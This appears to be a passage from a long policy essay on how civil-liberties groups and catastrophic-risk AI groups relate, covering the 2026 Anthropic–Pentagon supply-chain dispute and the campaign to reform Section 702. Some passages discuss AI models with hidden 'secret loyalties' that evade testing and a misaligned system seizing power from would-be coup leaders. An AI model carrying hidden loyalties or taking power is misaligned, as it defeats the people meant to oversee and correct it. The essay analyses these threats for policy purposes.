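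Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about both kinds of danger in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power or entrench it. The Chinese Communist Party came first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Their tools would be autonomous weapons, surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice. His main worry about drone armies is that a handful of people could operate one without anyone else's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues make the same point about soldiers.

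Amodei's surveillance example could have come from an ACLU lawyer. The US government could probably record every conversation in a public place without violating the Constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through that many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out how loyal each citizen is. He said he would support new civil-liberties legislation and perhaps a constitutional amendment. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he went further and called for closing the data broker loophole, a specific demand of the privacy groups.

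He is still an awkward ally. Critics accuse his company, Anthropic, of stoking fear to limit competition, and The Decoder reported that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps immigration authorities track migrants. In the June essay, Anthropic promised substantial financial backing for a bill on testing frontier models and for a plan on job losses, but announced none for the essay's civil-liberties proposals.

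### The case against the industry

Rights and anti-monopoly groups can make their case without assuming any great advance in AI. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), written for the AI Now Institute, treats AI as the latest stage of a long fight over the power of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. It argues that these companies are reshaping markets and public institutions, and that the public can't hold the AI industry to account without confronting them. According to a summary of the report, talk of artificial general intelligence and of a race between nations hides this concentration of power.

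The AI Now Institute says that AI disempowers people whether or not it works well, and that it often doesn't. If a faulty program wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, the vendor still has its contract, and that person may have nobody to appeal to. The claim that AI often fails has become dated since June 2025 (a year later, Amodei wrote that AI produces most of the code at major AI companies), but the argument doesn't depend on it.

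In July 2025 more than 90 organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan in response to President Trump's similarly named plan. They complained that lobbyists for large technology and oil companies were writing the rules at the expense of "our freedom and equality". They wanted teachers, workers, health-care providers, parents and the communities most affected to drive decisions about where AI is used, including decisions never to use some kinds of it. The launch statement, published by the AI Now Institute, sets out a shared mission and leaves detailed policies to the members.

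CDT, EPIC and Fight for the Future joined, as did trade unions and the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, but the ACLU and EFF did not. Among the bridging organisations, Economic Security Project and Demand Progress's education fund took part but Encode didn't. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety didn't take part either. The launch statement mentions neither bioweapons nor loss of control.

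### Who would seize power, and how

Davidson and colleagues fear a small group at the top of a government or an AI project. Amodei worries most about states, while AI Now worries most about companies and sees the government largely as their customer and helper. Kulveit and colleagues describe power passing to AI systems without anyone acting maliciously, as everyone responds sensibly to competition. Civil-liberties groups that primarily distrust the state are therefore closer on this question to Amodei and coup researchers such as Davidson than to AI Now, their nominal ally.

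Some routes to concentrated power also worry people in both communities. A coup is sudden and illegal, so courts can at least treat it as a crime, but the changes that Kulveit and colleagues describe are slow and mostly legal, as is the corporate influence that troubles AI Now. Both groups describe companies that use money to gain political influence and then use that influence to make more money. Amodei shares this worry. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2 percent of American output in his day and that Elon Musk's now exceeds that share. He also thinks technology companies have become reluctant to criticise the administration because the industry depends on government goodwill.

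AI Now and the catastrophic-risk writers disagree about superhuman AI. The coup researchers consider it a serious prospect that governments must prepare for, while AI Now considers much of the talk about it mythology that benefits the industry. If AI Now is right, a government that set up a special regime for superintelligence would be acting on the industry's marketing and might protect its companies from competition. But ordinary competition law will come too late if the coup researchers are right.

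In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced how six existing AI systems were designed and run in countries ranging from the United States to China. They found features that enable authoritarianism in both democracies and autocracies. Centralised systems, especially those run by security and military bodies, often escaped formal oversight. In fragmented systems, so many parties shared responsibility that it was hard to hold any of them to account. Six cases can't show how common either pattern is, but they count against the idea that dividing power among more organisations is enough to control it.

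### What the remedies would do

Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to audit their models for secret loyalties and to share the best systems with several independent bodies. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier. Amodei would deny advanced chips to China, give AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies of democracies, and then limit what those agencies may do with it. AI Now would organise workers and communities against the industry. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure and protect human influence, but admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the loss of that influence.

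The table below gives rough estimates of how six policies would affect the danger from each direction. The details of a law could change several entries.

| Policy | State power | Corporate power | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant rules for searches and data purchases | Reduces | Slightly reduces, since data brokers lose a customer | Little effect on accidents or misuse; makes a coup harder |
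| Whistleblower protection | Reduces if it covers officials and contractors | Reduces | Reduces |
| Antitrust | Slightly increases, through the enforcers' discretion | Reduces | Unclear: fewer dominant firms, but possibly more racing |
| Licensing of frontier models | Increases | Restrains developers, but may shield large ones from new rivals | Reduces if the tests are good |
| A single national AI project | Greatly increases | Reduces for most firms; increases for the chosen contractors | Unclear: less racing and better security, but a greater risk of a coup |
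| Restricted model release | Increases if officials decide | Increases for firms with closed models | Reduces misuse; may make a seizure of power easier |

Whistleblower protection looks best because it gives no one new power to forbid or monitor anything. Under the same kind of law, an engineer can report a secret loyalty in a military AI system, and an analyst can report an agency for buying location data unlawfully. Warrant rules are nearly as good, though they somewhat delay investigators who suspect a terrorist plot.

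Licensing is a harder issue for these coalitions. In June Amodei proposed that the government be able to block a frontier model after an outside test for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared this to how regulators treat aircraft. An official with that power could also hold up a model whose answers embarrass the president, so Amodei asked for safeguards against political favouritism. A narrow statute with quick court appeals would help, but it would not fully answer the anti-monopoly objection, because Anthropic can afford the tests far more easily than a new company can.

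Antitrust has the opposite weakness. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies into replacing people and dropping human oversight, so breaking up a dominant developer could speed up the process they fear. A monopolist faces less pressure to cut corners, but the public has less recourse if it does. Antitrust would work better alongside safety rules that apply to every competitor.

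The single national project is probably the most dangerous of the six. It appeals to people worried about extinction because a government could end the race among companies and guard the model weights with military security. But a few officials would then control the most capable AI in the country, which is close to the exclusive access that *AI-enabled coups* warns about. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of the paper gave another reason to oppose a national project. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust the AI with that task and could not easily use other people to keep it under control, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. Even someone who cared only about extinction would therefore have reason to want courts, legislatures and rival institutions to survive. This is the strongest argument that the two communities have a common interest.

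The shared argument against concentrated power doesn't remove the conflict between the remedies. To stop anyone from building a weapon, some authority must be able to watch or forbid what many people do, the problem that led Bostrom to imagine a panopticon. But preventing a few people from dominating the rest requires giving more people access to powerful tools, which some of them may misuse. Amodei acknowledges that an overreaction to terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly concludes that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions.

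Some safeguards make the conflict less severe. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends sunset clauses that shut down emergency AI systems, and independent boards that can revoke permission to use them. Amodei suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. He would also like autonomous weapons to be accountable to courts and legislatures, possibly by training them to seek out legitimate authority. That would restore something like a soldier's ability to refuse unlawful orders. But such a weapon would sometimes disobey its operator, and catastrophic-risk researchers have spent years trying to prevent AI from overruling people.

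### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement that began, "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. More than 700 people had signed the statement when it was released, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. The signatories included Steve Bannon, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

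The accompanying text listed civil liberties among the things at risk but did not specify how governments would enforce the ban. They would almost certainly have to monitor large training runs, and people could sign without taking a position on what such monitoring may record, an issue rights groups had already fought over.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The second text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), was much longer. Activists, union officials, clergy and researchers drafted it in a series of workshops, ratified it in New Orleans in late January 2026 and released it on 4 March (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, Future of Life Institute). It has 33 principles, although Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported 34. They include a ban on AI monopolies, a prohibition on superintelligence in much the same terms as the October statement,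 an off-switch for powerful systems, and criminal penalties for executives in some cases.

The organisations that endorsed it include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen, Common Cause, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Encode, Economic Security Project, Demand Progress's education fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and PauseAI also signed. The full list has about 300 entries, but some appear twice and others are tiny businesses, including a travel agency. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, according to the version published by the Future of Life Institute. One of them, the Project Liberty Institute, added that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work.

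The list of organisations does not include the ACLU, EFF, EPIC, CDT, Access Now, Fight for the Future, the AI Now Institute or DAIR. Some people close to these groups signed as individuals, including Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who runs the Signal Foundation, and Marc Rotenberg, who used to lead EPIC. Only about ten of the organisations behind the People's AI Action Plan also endorsed the declaration.

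Rights groups have some reasons to hesitate over the text. Under it, AI must not curtail liberty, speech, religious practice or association, and people should have power over their personal data, but it contains nothing about warrants, policing, facial recognition or racial discrimination. The six principles on concentrated power deal mainly with companies and the economy. AI companies should get no government bailouts, and neither governments nor corporations should decide major changes alone, but no principle in this group limits what police or intelligence agencies may do with AI. A free-speech lawyer might also object to compulsory labels on AI-generated content. Reluctance to appear beside the Future of Life Institute is a less likely explanation, at least for CDT, which joined the institute and Encode in signing a 2026 letter on workers, published by the Economic Policy Institute.

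Bannon's presence may also have kept some groups away. As Trump's chief strategist in 2017, he helped devise the travel ban that the ACLU fought in court. But none of the absent groups is known to have cited him as a reason, and the criticism that Dawn reported was of the institute itself, which figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accused of "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

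Bannon could offer an audience of Republican voters, which the ACLU could not, and he had already used it against the 2025 moratorium. But it would be hard to write a principle on the surveillance of immigrants that both he and EPIC could sign, and the declaration doesn't include one.

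## 2026: the Anthropic and Pentagon dispute over surveillance

On 4 March 2026, the day the Pro-Human AI Declaration came out, Anthropic received a letter from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth naming it a supply chain risk to national security. Congress had created that label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and no administration had applied it to an American company before. Hegseth applied it after Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Two lawsuits followed, and outside groups' briefs are a good record of who would defend such a company in court.

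### From contract talks to a blacklist

Few of the basic facts are in dispute, and Judge Rita Lin sets them out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some uses that civil-liberties groups might dislike, such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

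In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Chief executive Dario Amodei told Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote surveillance law. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

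On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If he didn't, Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on the 26th. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

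### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main argument was that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over military operations that the president and his appointees answer for. Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for the company's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

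The government's other argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. In a four-page memo, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government largely abandoned this claim in court, because Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but still feared that the company might secretly build its own moral judgements into a model before delivery. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed the only brief listed in support of the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that the military faces too much uncertainty if the supplier of an essential system reserves control over lawful uses.

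The worry about hidden behaviour should be familiar to catastrophic-risk researchers, because *AI-enabled coups* describes a similar danger, secret loyalties that security tests would miss. Lin cited the Pentagon's own testing of each new Claude model as a point against the government, but that testing can't fully reassure anyone who takes the danger seriously. The danger exists with every developer, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore rested on distrust of the company.

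The Pentagon had a reasonable case for buying its AI from someone else, but a much weaker one for stopping a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. Hegseth's two threats were also hard to reconcile, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that Claude endangered it.

### Who filed briefs

The ACLU and CDT made the surveillance argument in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). An agency can buy a dataset that shows the movements of thousands of phones without their owners' names. AI can match names to the phones faster than any analyst, then add browsing records and social media posts to show where people work, where they worship and whom they know. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, had already bought location data from American phones for two and a half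 years, and its staff needed only internal approval to search it.

The two groups then explained why a promise to obey the law would not prevent this. The Stored Communications Act dates from 1986 and does not cover purchases from data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for seven days of phone location records, but the Defense Intelligence Agency reads that decision narrowly and does not apply it to data it buys. Officials have also stretched legal terms in secret. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every American phone call under a law that covered only "relevant" records. A contract for "any lawful use" could therefore allow much of what Anthropic wanted to forbid.

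In a footnote to their brief, the ACLU and CDT cited Amodei's January essay for its warning that AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, so civil-liberties lawyers were treating a writer on catastrophic risk as an authority on their own subject. They were more guarded about his company. In another footnote, they mentioned reports that Anthropic had not objected to the use of Claude on data collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which can include Americans' messages. They wrote that this "invites important questions about where Anthropic has drawn its red lines". Their brief did not address autonomous weapons.

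EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and the trade group Chamber of Progress made a free-speech argument by joining the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic's Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) quotes an earlier brief in which these free-speech advocates called the designation "a textbook violation" of the First Amendment. They also argued that Anthropic expresses itself through its choices about what Claude says, so forcing it to change Claude's output would be compelled speech.

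That second argument could cause trouble for catastrophic-risk groups. If a model's answers are its developer's speech, a developer could use the same theory to challenge a law requiring models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a bioweapon. Courts might well uphold such a law given the danger, but the state would have to meet a stricter legal test.

Nearly 50 employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities, came closest to combining the two communities' concerns. They argued that even today's best systems are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human control, and that nobody should be able to use them for mass surveillance of Americans. They also feared that punishing Anthropic would discourage people in the field from discussing AI's risks openly. Their support is more persuasive than that of a group with nothing at stake, because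 their employers compete with Anthropic and could have gained from its exclusion.

Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights, the Abolitionist Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project supported neither side. They argued that the Pentagon's existing use of Claude was illegal because it left people too little time to judge whether a target was lawful. They accused both parties of "already jointly committing war crimes", including through American strikes on Iran. On this view, Anthropic's two limits were irrelevant because the company had accepted the uses that these groups considered worst. Civil-liberties and human-rights groups were divided about whether Anthropic deserved help.

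Catastrophic-risk organisations are harder to find among the briefs. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs in the Washington case from 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, retired military officers and several technology trade groups, but none from the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety or Encode. Lima-Strong and Hendrix name no catastrophic-risk group in their March survey of the California briefs either. The closest match was a brief from policy groups and writers, including the Institute for Progress, a technology and innovation think tank, and Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit.

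We can only guess at their reasons. Most of these organisations lobby and do research, and have much less experience in court than the ACLU. Groups that want to prohibit superintelligence may not have wanted to defend a company that builds frontier models. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, so support from groups with ties to that movement might have helped him more than it helped Anthropic.

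The main catastrophic-risk groups stayed out of the dispute, though they had a strong interest in the outcome. If the Pentagon can blacklist a developer for limiting what its models do, other developers have a financial reason to avoid such limits. Free-speech groups did take part, although they had stayed out of the fight in 2025 when OpenAI subpoenaed its critics, some of them AI safety groups.

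### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because Hegseth had designated it under two laws.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Early ruling | 26 March: court blocks the designation and the wider bans | 8 April: court leaves the designation in force |
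| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Next step | Government says it will appeal | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case, 13 October |

In California, Lin had to decide whether the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and that those actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions anyway.

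The best evidence for Anthropic came from the Pentagon's own memo, in which Michael wrote that the company's risk level rose partly because it was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance. The official record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Lin concluded that the government wanted to make an example of a critic. She also ruled that Hegseth had exceeded his legal powers and should have given Anthropic a chance to respond first. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

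The D.C. Circuit disagreed about the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported regulation. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority saw "ample support" for a national security risk. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail. The majority held that the president and the secretary must weigh such risks.

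Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Clearinghouse. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May she said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department". Katsas made the best point for the designation at the same hearing, saying that it hardly mattered what the current Claude would do because AI would be "totally different" within three months.

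Lin's account of the motive fits the evidence better, because Michael listed the company's public statements among his reasons. The majority was right that the government took no action until Anthropic had refused its terms. The refusal explains why the Pentagon ended the contract, but not why officials dwelt on the company's behaviour in the press.

Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems. Lin's order blocks Trump's ban on use by other agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. The Washington case was still open in mid-November. The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* reported that the government would appeal Lin's decision. The government's earlier appeal, of her March order,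 had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Neither court ruled on the legality of the surveillance Anthropic feared. Even if the company had won completely, the Pentagon could still have used another developer's model for it.

### Privacy by contract

EFF, in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), applauded the August decision but warned against relying on companies to protect privacy. It objected to officials and executives deciding in "closed-door contract negotiations" how much surveillance people must accept. EFF wants Congress to write the limits into law.

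The facts of the dispute support EFF, because an agency that wants to analyse bulk data needs only one willing supplier. Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater", and he may have been right.

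Anthropic also had no way to enforce its own rule. Lin found that the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or switch off a model it had delivered. It would probably have learned of a violation only from the Pentagon or a whistleblower. An American whom the military watched in breach of the contract would have had little chance of suing under it, because that person was not a party to it. A company can also change its terms whenever it likes, and Anthropic had already dropped most of its other restrictions during the talks.

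Limits set by companies have some value while Congress does nothing. A developer knows where its models fail, and can write a restriction into a contract much sooner than legislators can pass a statute. Anthropic's refusal also publicized an argument that people would otherwise have known little about. In a small way, it acted like a soldier's refusal in the theory of coups, because people who wanted to use a powerful tool had to ask someone who could say no. But the Pentagon quickly replaced Anthropic, and an army is much harder to replace.

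EFF and Hegseth agree that technology executives should not set the rules for the government. Hegseth would let the executive branch decide, within whatever the law allows, but EFF objects that the law allows too much.

### Is backing one company a coalition?

Anthropic's supporters formed a very large coalition under the loosest academic definition, which counts any set of groups on the same side. It would include the ACLU, the Catholic theologians and TechNet, a trade group that had opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. These groups agreed on little except that the government should not punish a company in this way.

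Writing a brief takes much more work than signing a letter, but the ACLU, CDT and EFF did that work for their own priorities, surveillance and free speech, and did not have to accept a catastrophic-risk demand in return. EFF explicitly said that it did not consider Anthropic "morally unimpeachable". Anthropic is a company defending its business, which it said stood to lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, so it cannot represent the researchers and advocacy groups who share some of Amodei's fears. Those researchers and advocacy groups did not file alongside the civil-liberties groups.

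The two communities did cooperate outside the lawsuits. Three days after the ACLU and CDT filed their brief, the Future of Life Institute and the ACLU both signed the March letter to Congress about surveillance. The absence of catastrophic-risk groups from the lawsuits was therefore not a sign of indifference to surveillance. The letter required less of them than a brief would have, but it went to Congress, which EFF thinks should set the limits.

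## 2026: the campaign to reform Section 702 surveillance

The Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI joined a fight that privacy groups had been in for most of two decades when they signed the March letter to Congress. Congress enacted Section 702 in 2008 and set it to expire unless renewed, so reformers get a chance to demand changes every few years. The latest deadline was 20 April 2026.

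### Two loopholes

To intercept someone's communications for foreign intelligence, an agency must normally show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 drops this requirement for foreigners abroad. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write general procedures for choosing targets, and the court approves the whole programme for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The agencies can then order American phone, email and cloud companies to hand over the targets' messages. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025.

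Section 702 doesn't allow Americans to be targeted, but the FBI can search the databases of collected messages, without a warrant, for those that Americans exchanged with targets. Privacy groups call this the backdoor search loophole. In EPIC's *45-day Extension of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026), a letter of 1 June, 78 groups complained that officials had improperly searched for journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

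In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. The bureau's own count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The drop is a reasonable argument for relying on internal rules, but the count depends on what the FBI treats as a search. The 78 groups pointed out that agents had run some searches through an "advanced filter function" and wrongly treated them as exempt from the new law.

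The data broker loophole comes from the Stored Communications Act, part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. The act restricts when phone and email companies may give customers' records to the government, but not to private firms, and it doesn't cover many apps. So a broker can buy the data and sell it to an agency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* describes how US Special Operations Command bought access to a location tool that drew on Muslim prayer and dating apps.

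A warrant rule for Section 702 searches would do nothing about these purchases, so reformers want a separate rule for them.

### What AI adds

Suppose an agency buys one file of phone locations, one of web browsing and one of card purchases, none of which includes names. The location file shows a phone that is at a house in Ohio at night, at a high school on weekdays and at a mosque at lunchtime on Fridays. One Saturday it was outside an immigration office during a protest. Public property records and the school's public staff page leave one likely owner, a chemistry teacher. The phone's advertising identifier also appears in the browsing file, alongside visits to a debt adviser's website and pages about early pregnancy. The purchase file shows that someone bought prenatal vitamins at a pharmacy while the phone was there, which identifies the card as hers.

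The agency now has her name, religion, politics, debts and pregnancy. An analyst could perhaps compile this profile from one phone in a day. An AI system could do it for every phone at the protest. That is the main change, because the agency no longer needs a reason to be interested in anyone in particular. If the teacher writes to a cousin abroad who is a surveillance target, the FBI could also search for those messages, provided it could connect her to an open national security investigation. If the phone is actually her husband's, parts of the profile are wrong, and she will probably never be able to correct them.

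The best evidence concerns the step of putting names to anonymous records. *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen et al., 2026) reports using language models to identify people behind pseudonymous online accounts, which it says would take a dedicated human investigator hours. The study used people's online writing, not location records, so it supports the example only by analogy. Location records may well be easier to match to a name, though, since very few people share both a home and a workplace.

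Patel (2026) argues in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* that using language models on messages agencies have already collected also erodes the safeguards for Americans. This could happen, for example, if an analyst asked a model to summarise a large batch of messages. The search rules apply when somebody looks for a particular American, but the analyst might read about Americans without entering a name.

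### From the March letter to the lapse

Reformers had three bills to choose from. The broadest was the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which two Democrats and two Republicans introduced on 12 March. It would renew Section 702 for four years and close both loopholes, with exceptions for emergencies. It would also require federal law enforcement to get a warrant for location, browsing and chatbot records. *Lofgren, Davidson, Wyden, and Lee Introduce Bipartisan FISA Reform Bill* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026) lists fourteen groups that endorsed the bill at the start, including the ACLU, CDT, EPIC and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, but no catastrophic-risk groups.

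A week later, 133 groups issued a letter, Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026). They asked for less than the bill offered. They wanted Congress to close the data broker loophole before it renewed Section 702, but did not ask it to require a warrant for searching messages already collected. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had just put bulk purchases of data in the news, and groups that had never worked on Section 702 could easily sign a request about feeding such data into AI.

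The White House and some senior Democrats wanted renewal without changes, and they had a serious case. HPSCI Minority's *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026), from the Democratic side of the House Intelligence Committee, says Section 702 contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing and that its targets include terrorists, weapons proliferators and hackers.

Speaker Mike Johnson struggled to find a majority for extending Section 702. In the early hours of 17 April, the House rejected a five-year extension by 220 votes to 200 and an 18-month one by 228 to 197, according to the Washington Examiner's *The weekslong FISA battle that ended in an overnight defeat*. It then passed a stopgap to 30 April. On 29 April it approved a three-year extension by 235 to 191, with the help of 42 Democrats, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers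 Law After Several Tries* (2026). The Senate would not accept that bill, and Congress settled for an extension of another 45 days. Privacy groups did not regret the loss of these bills, arguing that the five-year plan would have made it easier to use the data against Americans in court and that the three-year bill only restated existing law instead of requiring a warrant.

In early June President Trump derailed the talks by choosing Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's critics, as acting director of national intelligence. Even Democrats close to the intelligence agencies refused to renew the law while Pulte was Trump's choice. On 11 June a three-week extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, failed in the House by 218 votes to 198 (NOTUS's *House Fails to Pass Short-Term FISA Extension as Pulte Fight Drags On*). Section 702 expired the next day.

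Collection continued despite the lapse because the law keeps existing court approvals in force until they expire, and the court had approved another year on 17 March. Companies that refuse to comply risk a fine of $250,000 a day, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). If Congress does nothing before 17 March 2027, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target. The continued collection helped the reformers, who could reject a bad bill in June without causing an immediate loss of intelligence. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, accepted that the lapse was not "a horrific risk" but thought it irresponsible to run any risk that Congress could easily avoid.

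The letters probably did little to cause the lapse. Privacy-minded Republicans had blocked the April bills, and Pulte's appointment drove away the Democrats Johnson needed in June.

### Summer letters

On 18 June Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the lobbying group that had helped fight preemption, and thirteen others wrote to the leaders of the House committees in charge of the law. In the letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), they called for a warrant requirement as well as the data broker fix. They cited Lermen and colleagues for the claim that AI can do in seconds what takes an investigator hours. ARI publicised the letter and published its own guide to both loopholes, in which it backed the Government Surveillance Reform Act.

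Twenty civil-rights and privacy groups repeated the two demands on 18 August in a letter from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026). They gave the example of Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese-American academic whom FBI agents arrested at home while holding his wife and daughters at gunpoint. Officials had allegedly searched the Section 702 database for his messages. The Justice Department later dropped the case.

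### The defence bill

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties pushed for a quick renewal. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Mike Rounds wanted to attach one to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrived. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly, warning that Congress would pass "a very different 702" in early 2027.

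Privacy groups drew the same conclusion and preferred to wait. On 12 November, Demand Progress and 26 other groups, including the ACLU and EFF, asked congressional leaders to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden, the law's best-known critic, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). At the start of December the law was still expired, and it was unclear whether the defence bill would revive it.

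The same bill could limit the Pentagon's use of AI on Americans. The House once voted without objection to use an earlier defence bill to close the data broker loophole, but the loophole survived. By mid-October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). A week later the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged lawmakers to add protections for safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. On domestic surveillance, a clause that only told the Pentagon to obey existing law would add little, for the reasons the ACLU and CDT gave in the Anthropic case. Closing the data broker loophole would restrict the Pentagon much more.

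### What the AI groups contributed

Four groups that campaign on the dangers of advanced AI signed at least one of this year's main letters.

| Letter | Signatories | Advanced-AI groups | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 133 | Future of Life Institute, Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | Data broker fix |
| 1 June | 78 | Alliance for Secure AI | Warrant and data broker fix |
| 11 June | about 100 | None | Warrant and data broker fix |
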